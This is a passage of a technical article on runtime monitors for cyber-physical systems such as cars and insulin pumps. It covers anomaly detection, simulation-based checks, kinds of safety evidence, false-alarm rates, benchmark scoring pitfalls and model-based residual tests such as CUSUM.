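# Anomaly Detection and Simulation as Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems, and the Limits of Their Guarantees

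## What runtime monitors do and what counts as a guarantee

In a cyber-physical system, such as a car, an aircraft or a water treatment plant, software senses and controls a physical process. A runtime monitor observes the system while it operates and raises an alarm when its checks indicate a threat to safety. Some monitors check behaviour against a written requirement. Others use anomaly detection, which flags departures from a model of normal behaviour, or simulate the next few seconds to check for danger. Engineers use monitors when a system is too complex to prove safe in advance. A monitor does not provide that proof, and how much assurance it gives depends on the kind of evidence supporting it.

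### The control loop and the monitor's place in it

Every cyber-physical system runs some version of a loop of sensing, deciding, acting and physical response. In a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with brakes that slow it at 6 m/s², a camera and radar measure the road ahead. Software turns the measurements into a list of objects and decides whether to brake. If the software brakes, the car slows, the gap to the object ahead changes, and the sensors measure the new gap.

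Once the brakes engage, the car needs 20/6 ≈ 3.3 s and 20²/(2 × 6) ≈ 33.3 m to stop. If the monitor raises an alarm when a stationary obstacle is 30 m ahead, the alarm is correct, but the car still hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s. A miss is therefore a dangerous event with no alarm, or with an alarm too late to act on. A false alarm is one raised when no dangerous event is developing.

A monitor can read the raw sensor signals, the list of detected objects, or the command sent to the brakes. A monitor that reads only the object list inherits every error in it. If the perception software misses a stopped lorry, the monitor cannot raise an alarm about it. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that information about uncertainty can get lost at each boundary between sensing, perception, planning and action,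 so they do not accept a strong benchmark score for one model as evidence that the whole system behaves correctly.

The same paper places the monitor in what engineers call a Simplex architecture. A high-performance controller, which may contain learned parts, drives the system while the monitor watches it. After an alarm, a simpler fallback controller that engineers have verified takes over and brings the system to a safe state. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, stresses that detection alone cannot prevent harm and that the response has to begin while intervention is still feasible.

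### Why not prove the system safe beforehand

Exhaustive verification checks a model of the system in every state it can enter, under every input the environment might supply. Ten quantities with a hundred possible values each give 10²⁰ combinations. Some methods check whole groups of states at once, but for models that mix continuous physics with software modes, they still succeed only on small instances. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues) describes the same difficulty and adds that real-world testing can be too dangerous during development.

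Learned components are even harder to verify, and their size is only part of the reason. Engineers train a neural network on examples of pedestrians because nobody has defined a pedestrian in terms of pixels, and without such a definition there is no statement to prove. Testing is not enough either. According to *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, deep learning systems often fail to meet their specification in deployment despite excellent initial test results, because the inputs shift and nobody can generate enough test cases to represent the shifted data.

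A monitor avoids the explosion of cases because it checks only the current execution. It establishes nothing about executions that have not happened, and if it relies on observations alone, it can report a problem only after signs of it appear.

A runtime monitor can benefit even systems that have passed the strictest development process. In *Runtime Certification*, Rushby (2008) argued that certification had become good enough that accidents seldom occur within the operating conditions the designers anticipated. He expected software failures to come mainly from violated assumptions. In one of his examples, a Boeing 777 was flying near Perth, Australia, in August 2005 when the unit that supplied its autopilot with air and motion data restarted with two faulty accelerometers. The restart algorithm assumed that at most one was faulty. The autopilot then responded to essentially random inputs,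 and the aircraft made a series of wild excursions.

### Two traditions: checking requirements and detecting anomalies

Runtime verification grew out of formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. Older related mechanisms include the watchdog timer and the reference monitor that security engineers introduced in 1972. In the late 1990s, researchers began to generate monitors automatically from formal specifications. At NASA's Ames Research Center, Klaus Havelund and Grigore Roşu built a tool that checked single executions of Java programs against temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order and timing of events. The field's name comes from a 2001 workshop. Researchers still use the approach. *Specifying Monitors for autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a Saarland University thesis, shows how to translate aviation safety documents into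 monitors for uncrewed aircraft.

Monitoring can ensure only requirements of the form "something bad never happens". A monitor can never detect a violation of "the fuel pump eventually runs", because the pump could always start later. Rushby illustrates the problem with an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in February 2005 while other tanks held plenty of fuel. A faulty control computer was issuing correct commands, but they never reached the pumps. Adding a deadline, as in "the pumps run at least once an hour", lets a monitor check the requirement, because there is then a definite moment of violation.

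Anomaly detection came to safety engineering from computer security. Dorothy Denning proposed it in 1986 as a way to detect intruders, and others later refined it to catch viruses, since an infected program changes its behaviour. Rushby observed that a program with an activated fault also changes its behaviour, and he proposed using the method for safety. Security tools often derive their model of normal behaviour from the program's code, but if the code contains a bug, the model treats the bug as normal. Rushby therefore proposed building the model from behaviour recorded during thorough testing. A departure from that model may indicate a genuine error or a situation that nobody tested.

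The word "anomaly" now covers many kinds of problem. Abshari and Sridhar (2025), in *Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, count sensor faults, software bugs and worn actuators as anomalies alongside attacks, and criticise earlier surveys for looking almost exclusively at attacks. Their example is the 2003 blackout in northeastern North America, which began with a software bug and operator error and affected some 50 million people.

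A monitor built from requirements catches only what someone thought to write down. An anomaly detector needs no list of hazards, but it measures how unusual a reading is, which is only loosely related to danger. It misses hazards whose readings look ordinary. An unusual reading can also be correct. On American Airlines Flight 903, in May 1997, the display system of an Airbus A300 treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible and reset itself. The roll was real, and the reset blanked the pilots' instruments while they were trying to recover the aircraft.

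### Simulation before deployment and simulation during operation

Engineers use simulators for two jobs in this field, and the literature does not always make clear which one it means.

Before deployment, engineers run the system and its monitor through thousands of simulated situations, count misses and false alarms, and adjust the alarm threshold. Part of this work is falsification, a search through the simulator for a case that violates a stated requirement. Corso and colleagues list two related tasks, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. The same monitor software can be used throughout testing and deployment. In *Runtime Monitoring*, Nickovic, Brockmeyer and Teige (2019) describe monitors that run on a pure software model, on hardware connected to a simulator and on the real system. They warn that monitoring does not generate test situations or ensure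 that the tests cover enough of them.

During operation, the simulator is part of the monitor. It starts from the present state and computes possible futures, called rollouts. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a simple version for a car. At each decision step, the monitor takes the planner's proposed command, predicts the vehicle's state a fixed number of steps ahead, and rejects the command if any predicted state is unsafe or makes the mission infeasible. A fallback then keeps the car in its lane and slows it. *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (2026) combines forecasting with traditional written requirements. Its rules pair a condition on the past with an obligation on the future. For instance, if a pedestrian has stepped onto the road, the car must stop before reaching them. The monitor checks the condition against the recorded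 history and the obligation against each of several predicted trajectories. The reliability of its verdict depends on these predictions, which come from outside the monitor.

Simulator errors have different consequences in testing and forecasting. A test simulator that assumes too much grip between tyre and road makes the engineer underestimate the miss rate. The same error in a forecasting simulator causes misses, because the rollouts show the car stopping in time when it will not. A team that uses one simulator for both may never notice the error, because the tests and forecasts will be wrong in the same way.

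A forecast made at runtime also has less time than a test, which can run overnight. The forecast for the car at 20 m/s has to be ready while there is still enough road left to brake.

### Three strengths of evidence

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of safety in robotic manipulation, classifies safety evidence as formal, statistical or empirical. These categories also apply to runtime monitors with little change.

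A worst-case guarantee is a proof that a property holds in every case the assumptions allow, rather than with some probability. For example, if the car never exceeds 20 m/s, its brakes act at once and deliver at least 6 m/s², and its distance readings are exact, then an alarm at 34 m prevents every collision with a stationary obstacle.

A statistical guarantee bounds the probability of an error under stated sampling assumptions. One example is 95% confidence that at most 1% of dangerous events will pass without a timely alarm, provided that future events come from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

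A score on a test set is weaker than either. If a monitor caught 98 of 100 hazards, that result describes only those 100. It supports a statistical guarantee if the hazards were drawn at random from the conditions the car will meet. Usually they were assembled from whatever recordings were available, and then the score applies to the road only as far as one trusts those recordings to represent road conditions.

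Formal notation alone does not put evidence in a higher class. *SENTINEL* (2025), a framework for checking the safety of AI agents that control robots, writes its requirements in temporal logic but evaluates them on a finite sample of trajectories. It can miss violations outside the sample, so it claims no formal guarantee. The classes are also hard to combine. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) notes that probabilistic guarantees are hard to fit into larger systems that rely on traditional verification. A proof about the car's planner may assume that the object list is correct. If the perception software gets one list in a thousand wrong, the proof does not cover those cases.

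All of this turns on assumptions. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, a survey of the assumptions that research on cyber-physical systems makes, define an assumption as a necessary condition, presupposed in the analysis, for a guarantee to hold. They write the relation as

$$(m,x \models \hat{G}) \wedge (u \models A) \Rightarrow (w,e \models G)$$

Here *m* is the model the engineers analysed, *x* is the data and other material they used, *w* is the real system, *e* is its real environment, and *u* stands for all four together. If the guarantee *Ĝ* holds for the model, and the assumption *A* holds for this pairing of model and reality, then the corresponding guarantee *G* holds for the real system. If *A* fails, the real system may still operate safely, but the analysis no longer gives any reason to expect it.

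On a wet road the car might brake at only 4 m/s². It then needs 50 m to stop, so an alarm at 34 m comes too late. The proof is still correct, but it assumed stronger braking. Statistical guarantees fail in the same way when the inputs drift away from the recorded data, including those of conformal prediction, a method that sets alarm thresholds from recorded examples. Relying on a test score assumes that the road resembles the test set, and often nobody has stated this assumption. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that a safety claim specify the tasks and operating conditions it covers, the evidence and assumptions behind it, and the changes that would require a new assessment. Readers can use this list to judge claims about monitors.

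### What a run of failure-free trials establishes

The most common statistical claim in practice is that a system completed a number of trials without a failure. A short calculation gives the strength of this evidence.

Suppose each run fails with the same unknown probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Now find the values of *p* that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely:

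$$(1-p)^n < 0.05 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n\,\ln(1-p) < \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$$

Since ln(1 − *p*) is never greater than −*p*, every *p* above 3/*n* satisfies this. A clean record therefore rules out failure probabilities above about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This confidence describes the procedure, in that if *p* were above the bound, a clean record would occur less than one time in twenty. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for *n* above 30, as a caution against reading too much into reported complication rates of zero.

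For *n* = 300 the bound is 1%, so 300 perfect runs are compatible with a system that fails once in every hundred. For *n* = 1,000,000 it is 0.0003%, or three in a million, and a fleet that makes a million trips a day could still have three failures daily. Lowering the bound by a factor of ten requires ten times as many runs.

The derivation assumed that the runs were independent and that *p* was constant, and both assumptions are hard to meet in practice. Three hundred runs that replay ten situations with small variations provide much less information than 300 independent runs. A software update can change *p*, so strictly the count should restart from zero after each update. A team that finds a failure, fixes it and repeats the same 300 runs cannot claim the 1% bound. Runs in a simulator bound the failure probability only in the simulator.

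Only dangerous events count as trials when estimating a monitor's probability of missing one. If a million runs contain 300 dangerous events and the monitor catches every one, the bound on its miss probability is 1%, because *n* is 300. A million runs without a dangerous event can bound the false-alarm rate but not the miss rate.

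## Choosing what to detect, how early, and at what rate of false alarms

Before choosing an algorithm, an engineer has to decide which event the monitor should warn about, how far in advance the alarm must come, and how often the monitor may be wrong. These decisions determine which signals are worth measuring and how good the detector has to be.

### From the hazard to a signal

An anomaly detector built from data flags many unusual readings that are harmless. Abshari and Sridhar give the example of a temperature spike in an industrial plant, which could be an attack on the equipment or ordinary variation at peak demand. On the road, a carnival float moving slowly in the next lane resembles almost nothing in the training recordings, but the car can pass it safely.

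Tailgating is the opposite case. Suppose the car follows another at 20 m/s with a gap of 10 m. The leading car brakes at 6 m/s², and the follower brakes equally hard after a delay of *τ* seconds. By the time both have stopped, the gap has shrunk by 20*τ* metres, so any delay longer than half a second ends in a collision. Drivers in heavy traffic keep gaps like this every day, so a detector trained on recordings of such traffic treats them as normal. Similarly, a perception network can misread an image that closely resembles its training images.

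In hazard analysis, the engineer instead starts with the accident, then identifies the states that lead to it and the quantities that reveal those states. For tailgating, the accident is a collision with the car ahead, and the hazardous state is a gap too small for the speed. A suitable signal is headway time, which is the gap divided by the following car's speed. In the example, it is 0.5 s. The engineer can set an alarm threshold on headway even if half the drivers in the recordings fall below it.

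Some hazards have no direct signal. The car has no sensor for the grip between tyre and road, so the engineer must either infer grip from something measurable, such as wheel slip, or assume a low value and accept earlier alarms.

### The time budget

The car at 20 m/s needs 33.3 m to stop. If the detector takes 0.5 s to raise an alarm, the car travels another 10 m before it brakes, so it needs 43.3 m. An obstacle that the sensors first pick up at 40 m is then too close, because the alarm comes with only 30 m left.

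In general, for a speed *v*, a deceleration *a* and a total delay *τ*, a stationary obstacle must come into view at a distance of at least

$$d \ge v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

With *d* = 40 m, the delay can be at most (40 − 33.3)/20 ≈ 0.33 s. This has to cover the camera exposure, the object detection, the monitor's own computation and the time the brakes take to engage. If the monitor checks ten times a second and requires three positive checks in a row, waiting for the second and third checks takes up 0.2 s of the 0.33 s. Engineers accept this delay to reduce false alarms caused by a single bad frame.

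Reducing speed is an alternative to using a faster detector. Solving the same inequality for *v* with *τ* = 0.5 s gives 19.1 m/s, so slowing from 72 to 69 km/h makes the original detector fast enough.

The time available to detect a fault before it causes a hazard varies greatly between systems. In *Hybrid Knowledge and Data Driven Synthesis of Runtime Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues injected faults into simulated controllers and timed how long each fault took to produce a hazard. The average was about three hours for a system that delivers insulin and 6.4 s for a driver-assistance system. Engineers should not design a monitor around the average, because a slow monitor will miss the hazards that develop fastest.

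### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor checks the car once a second, and each check has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm. That sounds accurate, but there are 3,600 checks in an hour, so the monitor raises 3.6 false alarms an hour. Now suppose a dangerous event arises once in 1,000 hours of driving and the monitor catches 95% of them. Over 1,000 hours it raises 3,600 false alarms and, on average, 0.95 true ones. The share of alarms that are real is

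$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 3600} \approx \frac{1}{3800}$$

Catching every dangerous event would barely help, since only about one alarm in 3,600 would be real. Because dangerous events are rare, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. For half of all alarms to be real, the monitor could raise only about one false alarm per 1,000 hours, roughly 3,800 times fewer than now. A driver who gets 3.6 false alarms an hour will soon ignore them. If the alarm triggers the brakes automatically, false alarms endanger the traffic behind.

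A team needs to drive about 3,000 hours without a false alarm to claim, with 95% confidence, that false alarms occur less than once per 1,000 hours. This follows from the same reasoning as the 3/*n* rule for failure-free trials.

Time between false alarms is a better measure than a percentage per check, because what the percentage means depends on how often the monitor checks. At ten checks a second, a 0.1% false-positive rate means 36 false alarms an hour. The percentage also doesn't show when false positives cluster. If low sun blinds the camera for 20 s, the monitor may produce twenty false positives in a row, which the driver experiences as one alarm. Counting alarms per hour therefore requires a rule for merging them, such as treating positives less than ten seconds apart as one alarm. The engineer can then compare the result with the length of a trip and with how often danger arises.

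### A worked case: monitoring an artificial pancreas

An artificial pancreas regulates the blood sugar of a person with type 1 diabetes using a glucose sensor, a controller and an insulin pump. Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues built a monitor that sits between the controller and the pump, checks each insulin command and can replace it (*Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, 2021).

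They began with two accidents, complications from blood sugar that is too low and from blood sugar that is too high. The corresponding hazards are too much insulin and too little. Their signals were blood glucose, insulin on board (injected insulin that is still active in the body, which the monitor estimates from past doses) and the rates of change of both. They then went through the combinations of these signals with the four possible commands, which are to increase, decrease, keep or stop the insulin, and picked out those that could lead to a hazard. This gave twelve rules in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities. One of them is

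$$G_{[t_0,t_e]}\big((BG<BGT \wedge BG'<0)\wedge(IOB'>0\wedge IOB>\beta_6)\Rightarrow\neg u_2\big)$$

Here *G* means "at every moment between the start *t₀* and the end *tₑ*", *BG* is blood glucose, *BGT* is its target, *IOB* is insulin on board, a prime marks a rate of change, and *u₂* is the command to increase insulin. Under this rule, the controller must not increase the dose if glucose is below target and falling while insulin on board is above *β₆* and rising. Glucose slightly below target is common, but it becomes dangerous when combined with the insulin already in the body and a command to add more.

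Medical knowledge supplies the form of the rule but not the value of *β₆*, so Zhou and colleagues learned the thresholds from simulated runs that ended in a hazard. For a condition of the form "quantity above threshold", let *r* be the measured value minus the threshold. If *r* is negative, the rule fails to fire on a run that became hazardous. If *r* is large, the threshold is so low that the rule will also fire on many safe runs. An ordinary squared error penalises both directions equally and can settle on a slightly negative *r*. They minimised this function instead:

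$$\text{loss}(r)=E\left[e^{-r}+r-\frac{1}{1+e^{-2r}}\right]$$

It rises exponentially for negative *r* and roughly linearly for large positive *r*, and is lowest near *r* = 0.5. The learned threshold therefore ends up a little below the hazardous values.

The training and test data came from 20 simulated patients, ten in each of two simulators, Glucosym and UVA-Padova. Each run covered about 12 hours overnight in five-minute steps. For each patient the researchers injected 882 faults, such as freezing a variable or forcing it to its maximum. The runs became hazardous 34% to 39% of the time. In the later study they applied the method to OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, with rules on headway time and relative speed.

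They compared the monitor with several baselines. One applied general medical guidelines, such as raising an alarm when blood glucose is outside 70 to 180 mg/dl. Another used a physical model to predict the effect of each command. A third used the same rules as the monitor but without learned thresholds. The others were neural networks, including an LSTM, which is designed for sequences. The table gives F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of hazards caught). An alarm counted as correct if a hazard followed within a set window.

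| Monitor | Pancreas (Glucosym) | Pancreas (UVA-Padova) | Driving (OpenPilot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical guidelines | 0.73 | 0.41 | – |
| Physical model | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| Rules, thresholds not learned | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Rules, thresholds learned | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| LSTM | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The pancreas figures are from 2021 and the driving figures are from the later study. Learning the thresholds improved the rules everywhere, most of all in driving, though the LSTM still did slightly better there. The comparison with the guidelines deserves less weight, because the guideline monitor's results changed so much between two papers by the same group that they are weak evidence of how good medical guidelines are. On UVA-Padova, its score rose from 0.41 to 0.75 in the later study, and its false-positive rate fell from 99% to 7%.

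A false-alarm rate per check can be misleading. On Glucosym, the monitor with learned thresholds had a false-positive rate of about 1% per sample but 12% per run, or roughly one night in eight. If false alarms had occurred independently in 1% of samples, 78% of 150-sample runs would have had at least one, so they must have been heavily clustered. A baseline decision tree had a rate of 8% per sample and raised false alarms in 56% of the hazard-free runs. All these runs contained injected faults, so the rate on ordinary nights could be different.

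The monitor was better at detecting hazards than at preventing them. When it could correct the insulin commands, it prevented 54% of the hazards but caused 8 new ones through unnecessary corrections. The decision tree gave the longest warning of any monitor, yet it prevented only 40% and caused 227 new hazards. The physical model prevented 4%. Part of the problem is that a pump cannot remove insulin, so after an overdose the monitor can only stop the pump and wait.

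In the driving study, the alarm goes to the driver, who is supposed to take over. The monitor with learned thresholds gave an average warning of two to three seconds. At 40 mph, one of the simulated speeds, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² has to start braking about 1.5 s before it would hit a stationary obstacle. That leaves the driver between 0.5 and 1.5 s to react, which is tight for someone who was not expecting to brake.

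One result supports starting from hazards rather than faults. In 7.1% of the hazardous runs of OpenAPS, the open-source controller that the team paired with Glucosym, the hazard occurred before the researchers had injected a fault. The controller itself had caused these hazards, so a monitor that looked only for faults would have missed them.

The learned thresholds did not transfer well between people. For three patients listed in the 2021 paper, thresholds learned from other patients missed 21% to 28% of hazards, compared with 2% or less for thresholds learned from their own data. The simulated patients also did not eat or exercise during a run. Zhou and colleagues later tested the method on records from a clinical trial with 168 patients, and F1 fell to 0.86. The monitor also relies on correct sensor readings, which some other mechanism must protect.

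The rules may be incomplete. To test this, the researchers simulated an attacker who knew the rules and interfered only when none of their conditions held. With the learned headway thresholds of two to three seconds, these attacks caused no hazards. Some did cause hazards when the researchers lowered the thresholds below one second, and attacks could also succeed if the attacker found a dangerous situation that the twelve pancreas rules or six driving rules omit.

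### How scoring can mislead

Researchers usually compare anomaly detectors on recordings with the anomalous intervals marked. For years the standard scoring rule was point adjustment, which credits a detector with every sample in a marked interval if it flags any one of them. The rationale is that one alarm is enough to alert an operator, but the rule also rewards guessing, since a single lucky guess earns credit for the whole interval.

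In a recording of 10,000 samples with one anomalous interval of 500, a "detector" that flags each sample at random with a probability of 1% will on average flag 5 samples inside the interval and 95 outside, for an F1 of about 0.02. The chance that it flags at least one sample inside the interval is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%. If it does, point adjustment counts all 500 samples as detected. Precision becomes 500/595 ≈ 0.84, recall becomes 1, and F1 rises to 0.91.

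Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, showed that random scores could match the best published detectors under point adjustment. They also found that without point adjustment, an untrained model did about as well as existing methods. The second finding is arguably worse for the field, because a better scoring rule does not fix the problem.

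Point adjustment also ignores delay, which is a fault when scoring a safety monitor. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) criticises this too. An alarm on the last sample of the interval, after the crash, earns full credit. Kim and colleagues proposed giving credit only when the detector flags at least K% of the interval. This makes it harder to earn credit by guessing, but it suits a safety monitor poorly, because a late alarm that covers the second half of the interval can pass while a single timely alarm fails.

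A metric that limits detection delay fits better. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes a version of point adjustment that counts an anomaly as detected only if the alarm comes within the anomaly's first *k* samples. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) uses such a limit and offers scoring that counts each anomaly once, so that one long anomaly cannot dominate the result. The time budget sets *k*, so with ten checks a second and at most 0.33 s to spare, the car's monitor has to raise the alarm within about three checks of the obstacle coming into view.

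More recent evaluations often use measures that need no fixed threshold. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold varies, while a ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate per sample. Volume under the surface (VUS) measures extend both by adding a buffer of varying width around each marked interval, so that an alarm slightly outside the interval earns partial credit. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested these and other replacements for point adjustment by giving them meaningless scores on 250 recordings and counting how often the result reached 90% of that of the best of six real detectors. With one attempt per recording, meaningless scores reached that level on at most 11% of recordings for any replacement. When Lyu kept the best of 41 attempts, as a researcher might by reporting only the luckiest run, they reached it on 60% of recordings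 for the ROC version of VUS but 8% for the precision-recall version.

The difference comes from the base rate. Anomalies typically made up 0.34% of the samples in these recordings, so a random detector's precision stays near 0.34% however often someone reruns it. The ROC curve leaves out the base rate, just as the figure of 0.1% per check did for the car. The precision-recall version gives less protection when anomalies are common. On a benchmark where they made up 10% of samples, the best of 41 random attempts still scored close to the real detectors on 25% of recordings under that version. Lyu's tests also included no recordings from industrial control systems, so a team monitoring a water plant should repeat them on its own data.

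The buffer causes a smaller problem, because a wider buffer gives a random detector more chances to earn credit. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) proposes to correct for this by subtracting the score expected from a random detector:

$$\mathrm{Adj}(V)=\frac{V-\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{rand}}]}{V_{\max}-\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{rand}}]}$$

A detector that does no better than chance then scores 0 on average, and a perfect one scores 1.

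All these curves and volumes average over many thresholds, which is useful for choosing between detectors, but a monitor in a car runs at one threshold. A safety claim about the monitor therefore requires the share of dangerous events that triggered an alarm within the time budget and the number of false alarms per hour, both measured at that threshold. Repeating the count at other thresholds shows how much more harm would go undetected with each reduction in false alarms.

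## Detecting departures from a physical model

The rules in the artificial pancreas monitor compare measurements with thresholds, so they are only as reliable as the glucose sensor. A monitor can use physical laws to check the sensors themselves. If the inlet of a water tank is open and the outlet is shut, the level must rise, so a flat reading means that something is wrong with the valve, the sensor or the controller. A detector can automate this check by using a model of the process to predict each reading, then subtracting the prediction from the actual reading to get the residual. Noise makes the residual nonzero even when the plant is working normally, so the detector also needs a statistical test to decide when a residual is too large.

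### From a model to a residual

Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, start from the usual linear state-space model:

$$x_{k+1}=Fx_k+Gu_k+v_k,\qquad y_k=Cx_k+\eta_k$$

Here *xₖ* is the state of the process at time step *k*, *uₖ* the commands and *yₖ* the sensor readings. The matrix *F* describes how the state changes on its own, *G* describes how the commands change it, and *C* describes which parts of it the sensors measure. The random terms *vₖ* and *ηₖ* represent process disturbances and sensor noise.

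For a water tank with straight walls, the state is the level *h*, and the model follows from conservation of mass:

$$h_{k+1}=h_k+\frac{Q^{\text{in}}_k-Q^{\text{out}}_k}{A}$$

*A* is the area of the base and the *Q* terms are the volumes that flow in and out during one step. The level is therefore the running sum of inflow minus outflow, and both *F* and *C* equal 1. When engineers can't write down the physics, they estimate the matrices from recordings, which is called system identification. A cruder option is an autoregressive model, which predicts a sensor's next reading from its recent ones and ignores the commands.

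The true state is unknown, so the detector has to estimate it. A Kalman filter does this by running the model forward and then correcting the result with each new reading:

$$\hat{x}_{k+1}=F\hat{x}_k+Gu_k+L\,(y_k-C\hat{x}_k)$$

The gain *L* sets the size of the correction. For the tank it is a number between 0 and 1. A value near 0 gives most of the weight to the model, and a value near 1 gives most of it to the sensor. The best value depends on how noisy each is. If *R₁* is the variance of the process disturbances, *R₂* that of the sensor noise and *P* that of the error in the predicted level, then after a settling period

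$$\frac{P^2}{P+R_2}=R_1,\qquad L=\frac{P}{P+R_2}$$

For example, a tank's level sensor might take one reading per second, with ripples giving its noise a standard deviation of 19 mm, while unmodelled flows change the level by about 2 mm each second. Then *P* is 40 mm² and *L* is 0.1, so each reading moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the measured level.

The expression in brackets in the filter equation is the residual, *rₖ* = *yₖ* − *Cx̂ₖ*. In normal operation its mean is zero and its covariance is Σ = *CPCᵀ* + *R₂*. For the tank, this gives a standard deviation of 20 mm, slightly more than the sensor noise because the prediction also has an error. If the model and the noise assumptions are right, successive residuals are also independent, which the tests below rely on.

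### Testing one reading at a time

The chi-squared test reduces the residuals of all sensors to one number and compares it with a threshold *τ*:

$$z_k=r_k^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}r_k>\tau$$

With one sensor, *zₖ* is the square of the residual measured in standard deviations, so a threshold of 9 gives the 3-sigma test. With *m* sensors and normally distributed noise, *zₖ* follows a chi-squared distribution with mean *m* and variance 2*m*, so the engineer can look up the threshold for any false-alarm probability. For a false-alarm probability of 0.27% per reading, the threshold is 9 for one sensor, 11.8 for two and 14.2 for three.

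Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ accounts for how the sensors normally move together. Suppose two residuals have a correlation of 0.9. If both are one standard deviation above zero, *zₖ* is only about 1. If one is a standard deviation above zero and the other a standard deviation below, *zₖ* is 20, and the detector raises an alarm although neither residual is unusual by itself.

A small, persistent fault seldom pushes a single reading over the threshold. One remedy is to sum *zₖ* over the last *T* readings and use the threshold for *mT* degrees of freedom, as Griffioen, Krogh and Sinopoli (2022) do in *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*. The engineer has to choose *T*, and a long window dilutes the effect of a fault that has just begun.

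### Adding up small deviations

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, has no fixed window. For one sensor whose residual has standard deviation *σ*, it keeps two sums:

$$S^+_k=\max\!\left(0,\;S^+_{k-1}+\frac{r_k}{\sigma}-\kappa\right),\qquad S^-_k=\max\!\left(0,\;S^-_{k-1}-\frac{r_k}{\sigma}-\kappa\right)$$

The detector raises an alarm when either sum exceeds a threshold *h*, and then resets that sum to zero. It subtracts the allowance *κ* at every step because ordinary noise would otherwise accumulate and the sums would eventually reach any threshold.

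The right allowance follows from comparing two explanations of the data, as Maghsoodloo (2013) shows in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*. Let *s* be a residual in standard deviations. Under one explanation its mean is 0, and under the other a fault has shifted the mean to *δ*. For normal noise, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is

$$\delta s-\frac{\delta^2}{2}=\delta\left(s-\frac{\delta}{2}\right)$$

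A reading therefore counts as evidence of the fault only if it exceeds half the shift, and the best allowance is *κ* = *δ*/2. According to *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), a CUSUM with this allowance detects a shift of *δ* faster, on average, than any other chart with the same time between false alarms. A small allowance suits small shifts but slows the response to large ones.

A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, works through fifteen readings whose mean rises by about 1.3 standard deviations at the eighth. No reading crosses the 3-sigma limit, but a CUSUM with threshold *h* = 5 raises an alarm at the twelfth. Its upper sum climbs from 1.6 at the eighth reading through 3.0, 4.3 and 4.98 to 5.9 at the twelfth.

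Statisticians compare such tests by average run length, the mean number of readings until an alarm. It should be long when there is no fault and short after a shift. The values below come from *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, a technical article by the statistical software maker JMP. The textbook chapter omits the 0.25 row but gives nearly identical values for the others.

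| Lasting shift in the mean (standard deviations) | 3-sigma test on single readings | CUSUM (*κ* = 0.5, *h* = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM raises fewer false alarms than the single-reading test and still detects a shift of 1 standard deviation about four times as fast. The single-reading test is slightly faster for the large shift, and plants often run both. Neither does well at 0.25 standard deviations. The single-reading test then raises alarms only about a third more often than it does with no fault, so an operator could hardly tell that a fault was present.

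At one reading per second, 370 readings take about six minutes, and few plants could live with a false alarm that often. The comparison changes a great deal at realistic rates. For *κ* = 0.5, a standard approximation puts the CUSUM's run length at

$$\text{no shift: } e^{\,h+1.17}-h-2.17,\qquad \text{shift of 1 standard deviation: } 2h+0.3$$

With *h* = 5 these give about 470 and 10.3, close to the table. Raising *h* therefore increases the time between false alarms exponentially, but the detection delay only linearly. For one false alarm per 1,000 hours, *h* has to be about 13.9, and the CUSUM detects the shift after 28 s on average. The single-reading test would need a threshold of 5.14 standard deviations and would take about 16 hours. These figures assume that the residuals are still normally distributed five standard deviations from the mean. This may not hold, so the engineer has to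 check the threshold against long recordings of normal operation.

The recordings may also show that the model is slightly wrong. If a pump delivers 2% more than its rated flow, the residual has a small permanent bias, and a CUSUM will add up the bias as if it were a fault. The engineer can correct the model or increase the allowance, but a larger allowance also hides faults of the same size.

Murguia and Ruths run the CUSUM on the squared quantity *zₖ* instead:

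$$S_k=\max(0,\;S_{k-1}+z_k-b)$$

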